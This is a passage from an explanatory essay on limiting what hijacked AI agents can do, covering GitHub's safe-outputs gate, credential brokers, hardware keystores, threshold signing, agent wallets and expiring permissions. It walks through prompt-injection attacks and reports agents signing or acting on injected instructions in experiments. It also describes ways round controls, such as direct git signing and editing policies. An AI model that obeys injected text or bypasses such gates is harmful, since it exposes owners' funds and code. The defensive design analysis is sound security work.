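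4. The safe-outputs server checks the request's format. It refuses comments with more than 65,536 characters, ten mentions or fifty links, and tells the agent which limit it broke so that it can try again. This comment passes, so the server records it and reports success, although nothing has appeared on GitHub. When the agent tries to comment on a third issue, the server refuses because the run has used up its allowance.
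5. The agent's job ends, and Actions stores the file of proposals.
6. A detection job gives the proposals, any code changes and the original prompt to another AI agent, whose instructions are to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This agent has no write permissions. If it reports a threat, the workflow normally stops here.
7. If it misses the threat, the write job checks the format and the number of comments again. It replaces the malicious link with a notice that the domain is unauthorised, and alters any text that GitHub might interpret as a command. It also ignores the agent's choice of issue 12 and takes the number 88 from the event that started the workflow.
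8. The write job posts the comment under issue 88, with a footer that names the workflow and links to the record of the run.

The attacker wanted to post a link under every issue but managed only one comment, without the link, under an issue the attacker had opened. Only the detection stage depended on a model's judgement. In GitHub's design, the detector can block a proposal but cannot give it extra permissions, so an attacker who fools the detector is still limited by the fixed checks. Bhattarai and Vu, like Christodorescu and colleagues, would not base any guarantee on a learned filter.

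A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, works in much the same way. The agent edits files in its own workspace, and the trusted software turns the edits into a patch. The workflow's author can list which files the agent may change, and a separate check covers protected files. If the patch passes, the write job pushes it to a new branch and opens the pull request, by default as a draft. The project's main code doesn't change until someone merges the branch. In this case, the automated steps produce a proposal for a person to review, and a person makes the final decision, as under the read-and-recommend position.

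### Harm without secrets

GitHub warns that a hijacked agent can do damage without any secrets. It could overwhelm maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests, or fill a project's pages with offensive links. Under the safe-outputs limits, an author can rule out pull requests by enabling only comments, a maximum number of outputs prevents a flood, and content checks remove links.

If a workflow permits at most three new issues and the file contains four, the write job rejects all four, because carrying out part of a batch could leave the project inconsistent. But the maximum applies to each run separately, so if strangers can trigger the workflow, someone who opens a hundred issues can get a hundred comments. Workflow authors can also set the maximum to unlimited, which should produce a compiler warning.

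Content checks also depend on the settings. Under the specification, the write job filters links by domain only if the author supplies a list, and it leaves blocks of code untouched because altering them could break legitimate examples. No fixed rule can verify that a comment is true. A reply advising the stranger to fix the crash by switching off a security feature would pass every check if it contained no forbidden link. GitHub lists such content, which looks legitimate but doesn't suit its context, as a remaining risk and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

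A workflow author can also bypass the protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that they do not cover write permissions the author grants directly or custom jobs the author adds. In those cases mediation is no longer complete, and the theorem does not apply. The compiler's strict mode, which GitHub describes as the default, rejects direct write permissions for this reason.

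### Changes since March 2026

GitHub revised its specification from version 1.15.0 on 29 March 2026 to version 1.29.8 on 1 October. It is still a working draft, with a formal test suite listed as future work. Some revisions expanded the range of changes agents can bring about. In April, GitHub added an operation that merges a pull request, subject to conditions such as passed tests and completed reviews. In August it added one that approves waiting workflow runs, and in September it extended safe outputs to Linear, a separate service for tracking work. If merging is enabled and the author's conditions don't require a human reviewer, an agent's proposal can reach a project's main code without a person approving it.

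Other revisions tightened the write job's permissions. Since July, the job no longer requests permission to read a repository's code if it will only post a comment. Authors can also give each type of operation its own credential, so that the one for comments cannot start other workflows.

A third group of changes took decisions away from the agent. In August, GitHub required the software to discard any field in a proposal that the author's configuration doesn't declare. It also stopped letting the agent choose which existing comment to edit, then restored that option for workflows with a list of permitted comments. In September it applied the rule from issue 88 to adding labels, removing them and updating issues, so the destination comes from the triggering event unless the author specifies otherwise. These fixes all concern the context in the formal model. A gate that applies its rules correctly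 can still write to the wrong place if the model chooses what the rules apply to.

A revision of 23 September addresses a modern version of Hardy's confused deputy. To prepare a pull request, the safe-outputs server has to find the right copy of the repository in the workspace. The server holds a GitHub token, but the agent can write to the workspace. A hijacked agent could create a folder whose settings falsely identify it as another repository, and the server would use its own authority on a folder the attacker chose. The new rules require the server to consult a list from the compiler first, search only inside the workspace, and check that the author has permitted the target before it pushes anything. GitHub acknowledges that a false label can still redirect a permitted operation to a different folder, so the project must review the content.

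The specification also covers memory, through which an attack can bypass the gate and reach a later run. Workflows may keep files between runs, so an agent that has read a stranger's text could leave false notes for a later, more trusted run. Since March, GitHub has sorted runs into four levels of trust, from those limited to reviewed and merged content down to those with no policy. A run can read notes from its own level and higher levels, but not from lower ones.

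### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In GitHub's design, the model that reads the stranger's report also writes the proposals. The gate limits the damage, but the attacker still influences which permitted actions the model proposes. Two other designs try to remove that influence, and both can work with a gate.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described the dual-model pattern in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. The quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them using placeholders.

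If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`, store the summary as `$VAR2` and display it. The privileged model sees only the placeholder names, so an instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but cannot make the privileged model delete anything. The controller may pass an answer from the quarantined model to the privileged model if it comes from a short fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", because such an answer, like the low-bandwidth oracle's, cannot contain an instruction.

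In Bhattarai and Vu's design, a "planner" reads the untrusted documents and, unlike Willison's reader, may propose actions. A privileged "worker" executes what the gate allows and receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. An attacker can therefore still shape the proposals, and the design relies on the gate to stop the bad ones.

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions better than the data those actions use. Suppose the user says, "Send the report to the address in Bob's last email." The quarantined model extracts the address, the controller stores it in a placeholder, and the privileged model uses the placeholder as the recipient. If an attacker has tampered with the email, the report goes to the attacker, even though both models kept to their roles. A gate with a list of approved recipients would catch this, as would a system that tracks where each value came from,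 as the later research design CaMeL does.

Plan-then-execute designs need only one model, which reads the user's request and writes a complete list of tool calls before it sees any outside material. An ordinary program then makes the calls in order. For "email today's appointments to Maria", the plan would be to read the calendar and send one message to Maria. A malicious calendar entry might change the words in the message, but it can't add a third step or a second recipient.

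Both designs work poorly when the right action depends on what the model finds. An agent investigating the crash in issue 88 can't choose the next file to open until it has read the current one. A programmer can let the model revise its plan as it works, but any text it has already read can influence the revision. For sorting bug reports, the choice can often be reduced to a fixed list. The plan is to apply one of five labels, and the report's text affects only which one. GitHub's compiler imposes a looser restriction of the same kind. It fixes the types and number of possible changes before the agent reads anything, but lets the agent decide how to investigate.

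## Where keys are kept and who may sign

An executor that posts comments or pays invoices needs a credential, and the designs described so far keep that credential away from the model. Somebody also has to create, replace and cancel the credential, and restore access after an accident. An attacker who can't steal a key may still get a new one issued or change what the existing one is allowed to sign.

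A signing key is a private cryptographic key used to sign, and so authorise, an action such as a payment or a software release. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody can produce one without the private key. The signer is the isolated component or person that holds the private key, and it doesn't have to share that key because everyone else needs only the signatures.

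### The duties of key management

| Duty | What it involves | What a hijacked model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Creating the key from random numbers | Keep a copy for the attacker |
| Storing | Keeping the key and any backup where other programs can't read them | Copy the key out |
| Using | Signing a particular request | Obtain unwanted signatures, within the rules |
| Rotating | Replacing the key with a new one | Install a key that the attacker knows |
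| Revoking | Making systems stop accepting the key | Halt legitimate work |
| Recovering | Restoring access after a loss | Sign in as the owner through the "lost password" route |
| Changing the policy | Editing the rules on what the signer will sign | Approve the attacker's account, then ask for an ordinary payment |

A model should at most be able to use the key, since its work requires none of the other duties. Under the second position, it can do so only by sending proposals to a gate. A company might let an agent report a suspected theft and have a program suspend the key at once. An attacker could then stop payments with a false report, so only a person should be able to restore the key.

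Some systems use separate keys for requesting a signature and making it. In MetaMask's reference design for wallets that run on a server, the agent's side holds a key that identifies the requester, while a different key in an isolated environment controls the funds. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase does the same for software developers, whose requests carry a credential it calls the Wallet Secret. A developer who suspects someone has stolen this secret can generate a new one in an online portal, and Coinbase says the old one stops working immediately.

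Replacing the key that controls the funds is much harder. An ordinary blockchain account gets its address from its key, so if the key is stolen, the owner has to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it. This is a good reason to put the request credential, rather than the account key, on the machine more exposed to attack.

### Why control of the policy amounts to control of the key

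Coinbase's *Policy Engine* documentation shows what a signing policy looks like. Each rule specifies an operation, conditions such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted addresses, and a result (accept or reject). The software checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it rejects the request.

Suppose an attacker can't read the signing key but can edit the signer's policy. The attacker adds an address to the permitted list and submits a payment to that address. The signer finds that the payment complies with the policy and produces a valid signature. The attacker now has the money, although the key never left its protected storage. This takes one more step than stealing the key and probably leaves a record, which may help an investigator but won't recover the money.

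Coinbase requires a separate permission for managing policies through an API key, and a developer can leave that permission off the key that the agent's software uses. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, emails the owner a one-time code to confirm each new address rule on its agent wallets.

Emailed codes are a weak control if the agent also reads the owner's mail. Circle warns that an agent with access to the inbox can authenticate on the owner's behalf and perform every wallet operation. An assistant that handles supplier invoices may well need access to the inbox where they arrive. Even read-only access, which its developer might think harmless, would expose the codes that protect the wallet. The codes should go to an address the agent can't read, or the owner should confirm changes with a physical security key.

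A badly written policy can also give away much of the key's power without any attack on the policy. In a sample policy from Coinbase, one rule accepts payments of up to 1 ether to anybody, and another accepts up to 2 ether to a listed address. The list only raises the limit for that address, so a hijacked agent could still send 1 ether to a stranger, repeatedly. Coinbase also offers an operation that signs a bare hash, and for app users' wallets this operation supports no conditions. A program can't tell from a transaction's hash who would receive the money, so a policy that allows this operation may undo its own rules on addresses and amounts.

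### Credential brokers

Most services that agents use accept passwords or tokens rather than signatures. For these services, a credential broker does a similar job to the signer by adding the secret to requests somewhere the model cannot access.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the design of Managed Agents, a service that runs agents based on the company's Claude models. Originally, the harness, the credentials and the sandbox (the environment where Claude runs code and edits files) shared one container. To get the tokens stored there, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

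Anthropic's engineers considered limiting what each token could do, which they call "an obvious mitigation". They judged this insufficient because it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. For example, a clever enough agent with a token that can change files in only one repository could gain much wider access if one of those files controls an automated job with broader permissions. The engineers instead kept the tokens out of the sandbox altogether, in two ways.

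For code repositories, the set-up software uses an access token to copy the repository into the sandbox before Claude starts work. It also configures the local Git remote, the saved connection for exchanging changes with the original repository, to use the token. Claude can then fetch and upload code with the normal commands without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is kept while Git uses it. This matters because Git allows a remote's address to contain a token, and if this one does, any program in the sandbox could read it from a configuration file.

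For other tools, the service keeps tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and a call goes like this:

1. Claude asks to use a tool, and the request goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session.
2. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault.
3. The proxy calls the outside service with that credential and returns the result.

The harness never receives the credential either, so a fault in the loop that runs Claude can't leak it.

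Some programs won't run without a secret in an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes putting a placeholder in the variable and having a proxy replace it with the real secret as the request leaves the sandbox. Customers can store a secret in the vault but can't read it back. Customers who run their own sandboxes can build the same kind of proxy. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions the hosting company Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials at the network boundary.

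OpenAI offers placeholders too, and its proxy replaces them with the real secrets only in requests to approved hosts. Without that restriction, an attacker could get the agent to send a placeholder to the attacker's server and receive the secret. A careful proxy would also fill in the placeholder only where the service expects a credential. Otherwise, an agent could publish a token by writing its placeholder in a GitHub comment.

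Narrow scopes are still worth having, because a broker doesn't stop a harmful request that its own rules allow.

### Hardware modules

A vault is still software. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that the raw key has to be in some computer's memory when software uses it, and someone who can copy that memory can recover the key. The paper cites OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework that lost private keys in under five minutes after an email injection early in 2026.

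A hardware security module is a device that generates keys and signs with them internally. Smart cards and the trusted platform modules (TPMs) built into many computers do the same on a smaller scale. To get a signature, the computer sends the device the data and a handle, a number that refers to the key for the length of a session. No command makes the device reveal a key marked as non-exportable, so an agent that follows an instruction to print the key will fail.

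OpenSSH's monitor already worked like this in software and had the same weakness. The device can't determine whether a signing request originated with the user or with a stranger's email. Sambrook and Sovio tested this with three language models by giving an agent a signing tool connected to a keystore, with no other protection. In 108 trials, injected text instructed the agent to sign a document the user hadn't asked it to sign. The key stayed safe in every trial, but the agent signed the document in 18 of them.

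### Fixing the request before the agent reads anything

Sambrook and Sovio, of Huawei, built a set of checks in front of the keystore to deal with this. In the most important one, a trusted program records what the user wants before the agent reads any outside material, so nothing the agent reads later can change the record.

Their example is a programmer who has reviewed a patch and wants an agent to apply it and sign the result:

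1. Before the agent starts, the trusted program stores the programmer's request word for word and registers the hash of the approved patch. The tools for doing this are missing from the agent's list, so the agent can't replace either one.
2. The agent reads the repository, does its work and asks for a signature.
3. Ordinary software checks that the agent may use this tool and has signatures left. In the tests, a session allowed 15 signatures and lasted five minutes.
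4. The software computes the hash of what the agent wants to sign. If it differs from the registered one, the software refuses within a millisecond.
5. A second language model compares the user's request with a short description of the proposed action, including the file's name and size, and can block it. It never sees the file's contents.
6. If the agent has fetched a web page during the session, a person must approve the signature. No answer within the time limit counts as a refusal.
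7. The hardware signs.

If the programmer asks the agent to write the fix, there is no approved patch whose hash can be registered. A person must then approve every signature, which brings the design back towards read-and-recommend.

Across 144 trials, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the checks and never with them. Those trials include 36 attempts to steal the key, in which the unprotected agent could read a key file that the protected system didn't have. With no successes in 144 trials, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, but the mechanism matters more than the statistics because a different document has a different hash, however the model behaves. The checks blocked none of the 10 legitimate tasks that the models attempted with the checks on.

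The second language model did much worse on its own. In one test, the user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, and a poisoned tool description steered the agent to another file. No attack succeeded in 60 trials when that file was named `appendix_b.txt`, but the model blocked none of 60 requests when the file was named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. Sambrook and Sovio keep the model only to reduce the number of requests that reach a person, and say none of their guarantees depend on it.

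Their results for requests with no registered hash need more caution. Attack success also fell to zero for these requests, but only because nobody answered the approval requests and the software treated no answer as a refusal. In the matching test with a legitimate request, the software approved the request automatically. The experiments therefore show that the system asks a person for approval, but they don't test whether that person would notice a bad document.

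Sambrook and Sovio ran the attacks against a software emulator of a keystore. They confirmed that the system also works with a physical TPM but didn't repeat the attacks on it. A signature took about 10 milliseconds with the emulator and 350 milliseconds with the TPM. Including the second model raised the TPM time to more than a second. That is fast enough for signing software releases but too slow for a busy web service.

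They also describe how a common Git setup can remove the whole benefit. Programmers often set up Git to sign directly through the same hardware. If the agent can run shell commands on such a machine and both routes use the same key, an ordinary `git commit` produces a signature without going through any of the checks. The remedy is to give the agent's route a separate key and to have no direct route on machines the agent can reach.

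### Enclaves and attestation

A hardware module performs a fixed set of cryptographic operations and usually can't apply rules about payees and amounts. A separate program applies those rules before passing requests to the module, and an attacker who takes over that program can have anything signed. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the machine's own administrators can't look into. It can run any program, so the rules can run in the same protected place as the key.

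*Powering programmable crypto wallets at Coinbase with AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how Coinbase runs its signer in an enclave with no permanent storage, remote login or general network access. The signer can communicate only with its host machine and, through a relay, with Amazon's key management service.

The enclave can't store anything, so the wallets' private keys stay outside it in encrypted form. Each private key has its own encryption key, and a master key in the key management service encrypts those encryption keys. When the enclave starts, the software underneath it hashes the program's contents and signs the hashes, a process called attestation. The enclave attaches the signed hashes to its requests, and the key management service lets it use the master key only if the hashes match the values in the service's access rules. If someone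 alters the signer's program, the hashes change and the program can't decrypt any wallet's private key.

Coinbase's own staff can't get a payment signed just by sending the enclave a request, because the enclave checks each request for the developer's signature. But a thief might steal the developer's credential, so AWS says the signer "must not blindly sign every authenticated request". Before signing, the signer checks that the developer's policy on destination and amount has been applied. Creating a wallet or signing usually takes less than 200 milliseconds inside the signer.

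Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program works correctly. A program with a bug in its payee check would still produce valid measurements. Anyone who can edit the key management service's access rules could also add the measurements of a different program, which could then decrypt the keys. Permission to change those rules is therefore as sensitive as the key itself, as is permission to change signing policies.

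### Splitting a key between several holders

Threshold signing splits a key so that no one place holds all of it. In a two-of-three scheme, three holders each have a share, and signing requires any two of them. The method is easiest to follow with Schnorr signatures, because their formula combines the secret parts only by addition.

Start with a single signer. G is a public point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply G by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The private key is a number x, and the public key is X = x·G. All calculations with numbers use remainders after division by a large prime q. To sign a message m, the signer does the following:

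1. Pick a new random number r and compute R = r·G.
2. Compute c = H(R, X, m), where H is a hash function.
3. Compute s = r + c·x.

The signature is the pair (R, s). To check it, anyone can compute c and test whether s·G = R + c·X.

To split x, pick a random number a and draw the line f(z) = x + a·z. The shares are the line's values at 1, 2 and 3:

x₁ = x + a, x₂ = x + 2a, x₃ = x + 3a

Any two points determine the line and therefore its value at zero, which is x. For the first two holders, x = 2x₁ − x₂. A single share reveals nothing more about x than the public key does, because every possible x fits that share for some slope a.

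The holders never need to put x back together. To sign, the first two pick random numbers r₁ and r₂ and exchange r₁·G and r₂·G, whose sum is R. Both compute c as before. Each then produces a part of the signature:

s₁ = r₁ + 2c·x₁

s₂ = r₂ − c·x₂

The parts add up to s = (r₁ + r₂) + c·(2x₁ − x₂), which equals r + c·x, where r = r₁ + r₂. This is an ordinary signature under the ordinary public key.

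For example, let q = 101, x = 20 and a = 7, so the shares are 27, 34 and 41. With r₁ = 5, r₂ = 9 and c = 3, the first part is 5 + 162 = 167, which is 66 modulo 101. The second is 9 − 102 = −93, which is 8 modulo 101. Their sum is 74, the same result a single signer with r = 14 would get from 14 + 60.

The first share can go to the executor and the second to a policy service, a program that checks payments against rules. The owner keeps the third offline for emergencies. To make a payment, the executor sends the full details to the policy service. If the payment breaks a rule, the service doesn't return s₂, and the executor can't complete the signature with s₁ alone. The service can't make a payment by itself either.

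The veto works only if the service computes c itself from the payment it has checked. If it accepts c from the executor, a hijacked executor could show it one payment and have it sign another. The owner's recovery share also has to stay off the executor's machine, because the first and third shares can produce a signature without the policy service. This is useful if the service breaks down, but a hijacked executor with access to both shares could use them to bypass the veto.

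In a two-of-two scheme, every signature needs both shares, so no other pair of shares can be used to bypass a veto. However, losing either share locks the wallet unless somebody has a backup.

The protocol above leaves out some protections. Whoever draws the line knows x, so real systems have the holders create the shares jointly. The simple protocol also lets an attacker who takes part in many signings at once forge signatures. Protocols such as FROST prevent this by having each holder use two random numbers, combined in a way that depends on the message. Ethereum accounts normally use another signature formula, ECDSA, which needs a more complicated protocol to split because it multiplies secret values together.

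### Coinbase's Agentic Wallets

Reppel and Nickerson (2026) announced Coinbase's wallets for AI agents on 11 February in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. They complain that agents can recommend a trade but can't carry it out, and must wait for a person at every financial decision. The wallets let an agent spend, trade and earn money without asking each time.

According to Coinbase's *Security* documentation, its developer wallets generate and use their keys inside Nitro enclaves, and the keys never leave the enclaves in readable form. The agent works through a command-line program or a set of tools. Coinbase says the agent can hold, send and trade digital dollars and pay for services without accessing a private key. Before a transfer goes to the blockchain, software screens it against the US government's sanctions list.

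Many of the payments use x402, a protocol that lets a website charge a program for each request. The owner sets a limit per payment and a limit per session in the wallet's own interface, and Coinbase says agents can't change them. Its examples are 5 cents per payment and 5 dollars per session. With these settings, an attacker who steers the agent could have it buy a worthless 5-cent service a hundred times before the session limit stops it. Payments are immediate, and refunds depend on the seller. Since the 5-dollar limit applies to a single session, the owner also needs to control how often the agent can start a new one.

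Agentic Wallets withhold the key from the model but let it decide on payments. The product therefore belongs with the third position, in which an agent has limited permissions of its own. Someone who reads only that keys are "never exposed" to the model might expect more protection than the product provides.

The owner signs in with a code sent by email, and Coinbase ties the wallet to that email account. Anyone who loses access to the account must first recover it through the email provider. Recovering the wallet is therefore only as secure as recovering the email account, and Circle's warning about inboxes seems to apply here too.

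Coinbase uses stronger protection for the limits in a separate product, Coinbase for Agents, which lets AI tools trade from a customer's account. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that the company added Agent Controls to the product on 11 November. Customers can cap each trade and the total over 24 hours, and can set a percentage loss at which trading stops. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* explains that the limits run on Coinbase's servers, outside the agent, and that changing them requires the customer's password and a second form of identification. Customers still bear the risk of trades their agents make within the limits.

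### A supplier's invoice for 4,800 dollars

Suppose a company's assistant reads invoices from suppliers and proposes payments. The company's bank accepts payment orders signed with the company's key, which only the signer holds. The signer applies three rules:

- The receiving account must be on the payee list.
- No payment may exceed 10,000 dollars.
- The day's payments may not exceed 40,000 dollars in total.

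Two members of the finance staff must approve any change to the rules or the list, using logins that the assistant can't access.

A paper supplier sends an invoice for 4,800 dollars. The assistant reads it and submits a proposal with the supplier's account number, the amount and the invoice number. The signer has already approved 21,500 dollars that day, so this payment would bring the total to 26,300. The proposal passes every check, so the signer signs it.

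The order it signs needs to be specific. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, argues that protecting a person means limiting everything a signed object lets others do. It proves, within its formal model, that such an object must restrict the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. If the merchant's order had no expiry date, someone could hold it back and use it next month. If it limited each payment but not the total, someone might collect 4,800 dollars repeatedly.

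Two more invoices arrive the same day. One appears to come from another listed supplier and includes a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant accepts the change and proposes paying 4,800 dollars to the new account. The other comes from the paper merchant, which bills 7,900 dollars for an order that should have cost 4,800.

| Proposal | Account on the list? | Within 10,000 dollars? | Day's total if paid | Result |
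|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 dollars to the merchant | Yes | Yes | 26,300 dollars | Signed |
| 4,800 dollars to the changed account | No | Yes | 31,100 dollars | Refused |
| 7,900 dollars to the merchant | Yes | Yes | 34,200 dollars | Signed |

The signer refuses to pay the changed account, however convincing the letter is, because the account is not on the list. A policy like Coinbase's sample, which sets a lower limit for unlisted payees instead of banning them, might have allowed the payment. The fraudster's best move is to telephone the finance staff and persuade them to update the list. If the staff update it without calling the supplier on a number they already have, the signer will approve the next proposal to pay that account.

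The inflated bill passes because no rule compares it with what the company ordered. The signer limits the loss, but four padded bills of 10,000 dollars each could still go through in one day, leaving no allowance for other suppliers. An assistant can also get around the limit per payment by splitting a 12,000-dollar payment that would be refused into two of 6,000.

Even the daily limit depends on careful programming. If the signer has approved 35,000 dollars and two proposals for 4,800 dollars each arrive together, it may check both against the old total and sign both, bringing the day's total to 44,600 dollars. To prevent this, it has to reserve each amount before it checks the next proposal.

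To catch the inflated bill, the company needs information from outside the invoice. Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying their timing rule to payments by fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. A program could take both from the purchase order and the supplier's file when the company places the order. The signer would then accept a payment of 4,800 dollars for that order and reject one of 7,900. It would also reject a legitimate invoice that included an unexpected delivery charge, and someone in finance would have to review it.

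## The view that a model should hold small, expiring permissions of its own

Checking each payment against a purchase order works when a company knows in advance what it will buy, but what some agents need to buy becomes clear only during the task. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes an agent that watches the collateral behind a financial position. When the collateral's price becomes volatile, the agent buys a detailed price feed from an approved supplier and attaches the receipt to its risk report. Contracts, vendor accounts and invoices are far too slow for a single data request. But Gong considers it unacceptable to give the agent an unlimited company card or private key.

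Under the third position, the agent gets limited permissions and uses them at its own discretion until they expire. Supporters say that people can't usefully review large numbers of small actions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a person who nearly always clicks "approve" may well miss a request that should be refused. Supporters would rather have people set limits once, carefully.

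They also argue that a small loss can be worth accepting. An employer who hands out 200 dollars of petty cash knows that somebody may lose or steal it, but doesn't check every purchase of stamps because checking would cost more than the occasional loss.

A defender of the read-and-recommend view can reply that fast work doesn't always need a model with permissions. An ordinary program could buy the price feed whenever volatility passes a threshold. Supporters of a gate can add that a gate decides in milliseconds, so the need for speed is an argument against human approval, not against gates. Small, expiring permissions do have a practical advantage over a gate, because many services already let the owner issue a limited credential, whereas somebody has to write a gate's rules and build an executor for each service.

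### Scoped tokens in practice

Parkinson and colleagues use a coding assistant connected to GitHub to show the difference a scoped token makes. If the user gives the assistant an older type of access token with full repository scope, it has about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and all of them work in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools in one repository. In a reported attack, text in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this.

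The difficulty is that the next task may need different permissions. Fixing a failed build requires permission to write code, and the task after that may involve another repository. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and operations, but somebody still has to choose the right repositories and operations for each task.

In guidance published in July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, a named human owner and roles that match small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket". The agent normally has very little access. It gets more only for a job that needs it, and loses the extra access automatically when the job ends. Microsoft warns that a team can give an agent a broad reading role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, grant more access than it needs and never revisit the decision. Access to email, files and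 code may also look harmless in each system separately but be damaging in combination.

Microsoft sells identity and security software that can implement this advice, and the guidance reports no test of how much harm the advice prevents. People who hold the stricter positions can also reply, as Anthropic's engineers argued when they moved tokens out of Claude's sandbox, that a limited token is safe only if its owner has correctly predicted everything a capable agent could do with it.

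### Cloudflare's shrinking permissions

In *The Agent Access Model*, which the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock proposes a more detailed design. Each task gets its own credential, which expires no later than the task ends. The credential works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never sees, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. The agent as a whole therefore holds the permission, and the model decides how to use it.

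The DPoP standard can tie a token to a key in this way, but its proof covers only a web request's method and address, so someone could change the contents without invalidating the proof. Silverlock therefore has the harness freeze the complete request, check it and send exactly what it checked.

The most original part is a "Trust Ratchet", which removes permissions during a task and never restores them. Silverlock illustrates it with an agent that compares a payment processor's nightly report with a company's ledgers:

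1. The agent gets ten minutes. It may fetch the processor's report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.
2. The agent requests the report, which the company's policy classifies as protected. The harness holds the report back while the software closes the routes to the processor and its support desk. It releases the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.
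3. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains injected text asking it to attach the full account history to a support case.
4. The agent tries to do so. The harness refuses, and the network separately blocks any direct connection.
5. The agent can still post its summary, which consists of a status and some totals, with no room for free text.

The injection fails because the agent lost outbound access before it received any sensitive data. The same restriction would stop an uncompromised agent from opening a support case about a real discrepancy; opening one would require a newly authorised task. Silverlock accepts this limitation. He also says that data could still leak through a compromised destination that the policy allows, a summary format that is too loose, or a connection outside the controls. He recommends building the system on a programmable network and computing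 platform, which is a product Cloudflare sells. He gives no measurements.

Someone who favours gates could fairly say that much of this design is their own approach, because ordinary software checks every request and a trusted program posts the summary. The agent has more freedom than under GitHub's safe outputs mainly because it acts during its run instead of leaving a file of proposals for later.

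### Passing on less than one has

Agents often hand work to other agents, which then need permissions too. If an agent forwarded its own token, the second agent could do everything the first can. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential for web services whose permissions any holder can narrow without asking the issuer.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key with some text to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The service keeps a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier and the code

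s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

Suppose the holder wants a helper to have read access only. The holder adds the restriction, or caveat, "read only" and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only").

The helper receives the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. It can add "expires at 15:00" by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 15:00") before passing the token on again. When someone presents the token, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks that every caveat holds. The last holder can't remove the expiry time, because that would require s₁, which nobody can recover from s₂.

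*AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, argues that caveats are too simple to express budgets, limits on a tool's parameters or time limits. The claim about time limits seems too strong, since *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that macaroons typically carry an expiry caveat. Budgets are harder because a token can't record how often it has been used, and a copied token has the same caveats as the original, so the service must keep the count.

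*CAPMAS* (2026) points out a narrower weakness. Agents in the middle of a chain lack the secret key, so they can't verify the caveats they read. Two dishonest agents on either side of an honest one could show it a false list and persuade it to add a caveat it would otherwise leave out.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies the same idea of shrinking permissions to individual tool calls. In its banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. To get it, the agent must state an approved purpose and already hold permission to check the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own request, so the agent can't pay an account number found only in a stranger's document. If the agent delegates the permission to a helper, the helper's version covers the same action and resource, lasts no longer than the original,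 allows no more calls and permits fewer further delegations.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran two OpenAI models through 949 attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. AgentCap reduced the attacks' success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% for GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero for GPT-5.4. Across AgentDojo and another test, the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers ran each condition only once. They wrote the AgentDojo policies before running the test but after reading its tool and task descriptions, whereas a company can't read its agents' future tasks.

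In a smaller experiment with a scripted attack, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only an expiry time and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that such limits can't distinguish a legitimate call from one an attacker wants. AgentCap's protection comes mostly from the program that examines each request before issuing a token, and that program acts as a gate.

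### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues deal with the problem of the next task by letting an agent's permissions expand temporarily. The agent always holds a small baseline set of permissions. The owner sets a wider set that it may draw on, and the organisation's security staff limit dangerous combinations. The issuer, a program outside the model, grants the extra permissions for a limited time.

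| What the agent asks for | Who decides | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| More access within the envelope, with enough budget | The issuer, automatically | A loan of up to 60 minutes for reading or 20 for writing |
| More access within the envelope, without enough budget | The owner | A top-up for the approved items, which expires with the loans |
| Access outside the envelope | The owner, by changing the policy | Refused until then |
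| A combination above the ceiling | Nobody, however much budget remains | Refused |

Loans use up a budget that refills over time. The price per minute is

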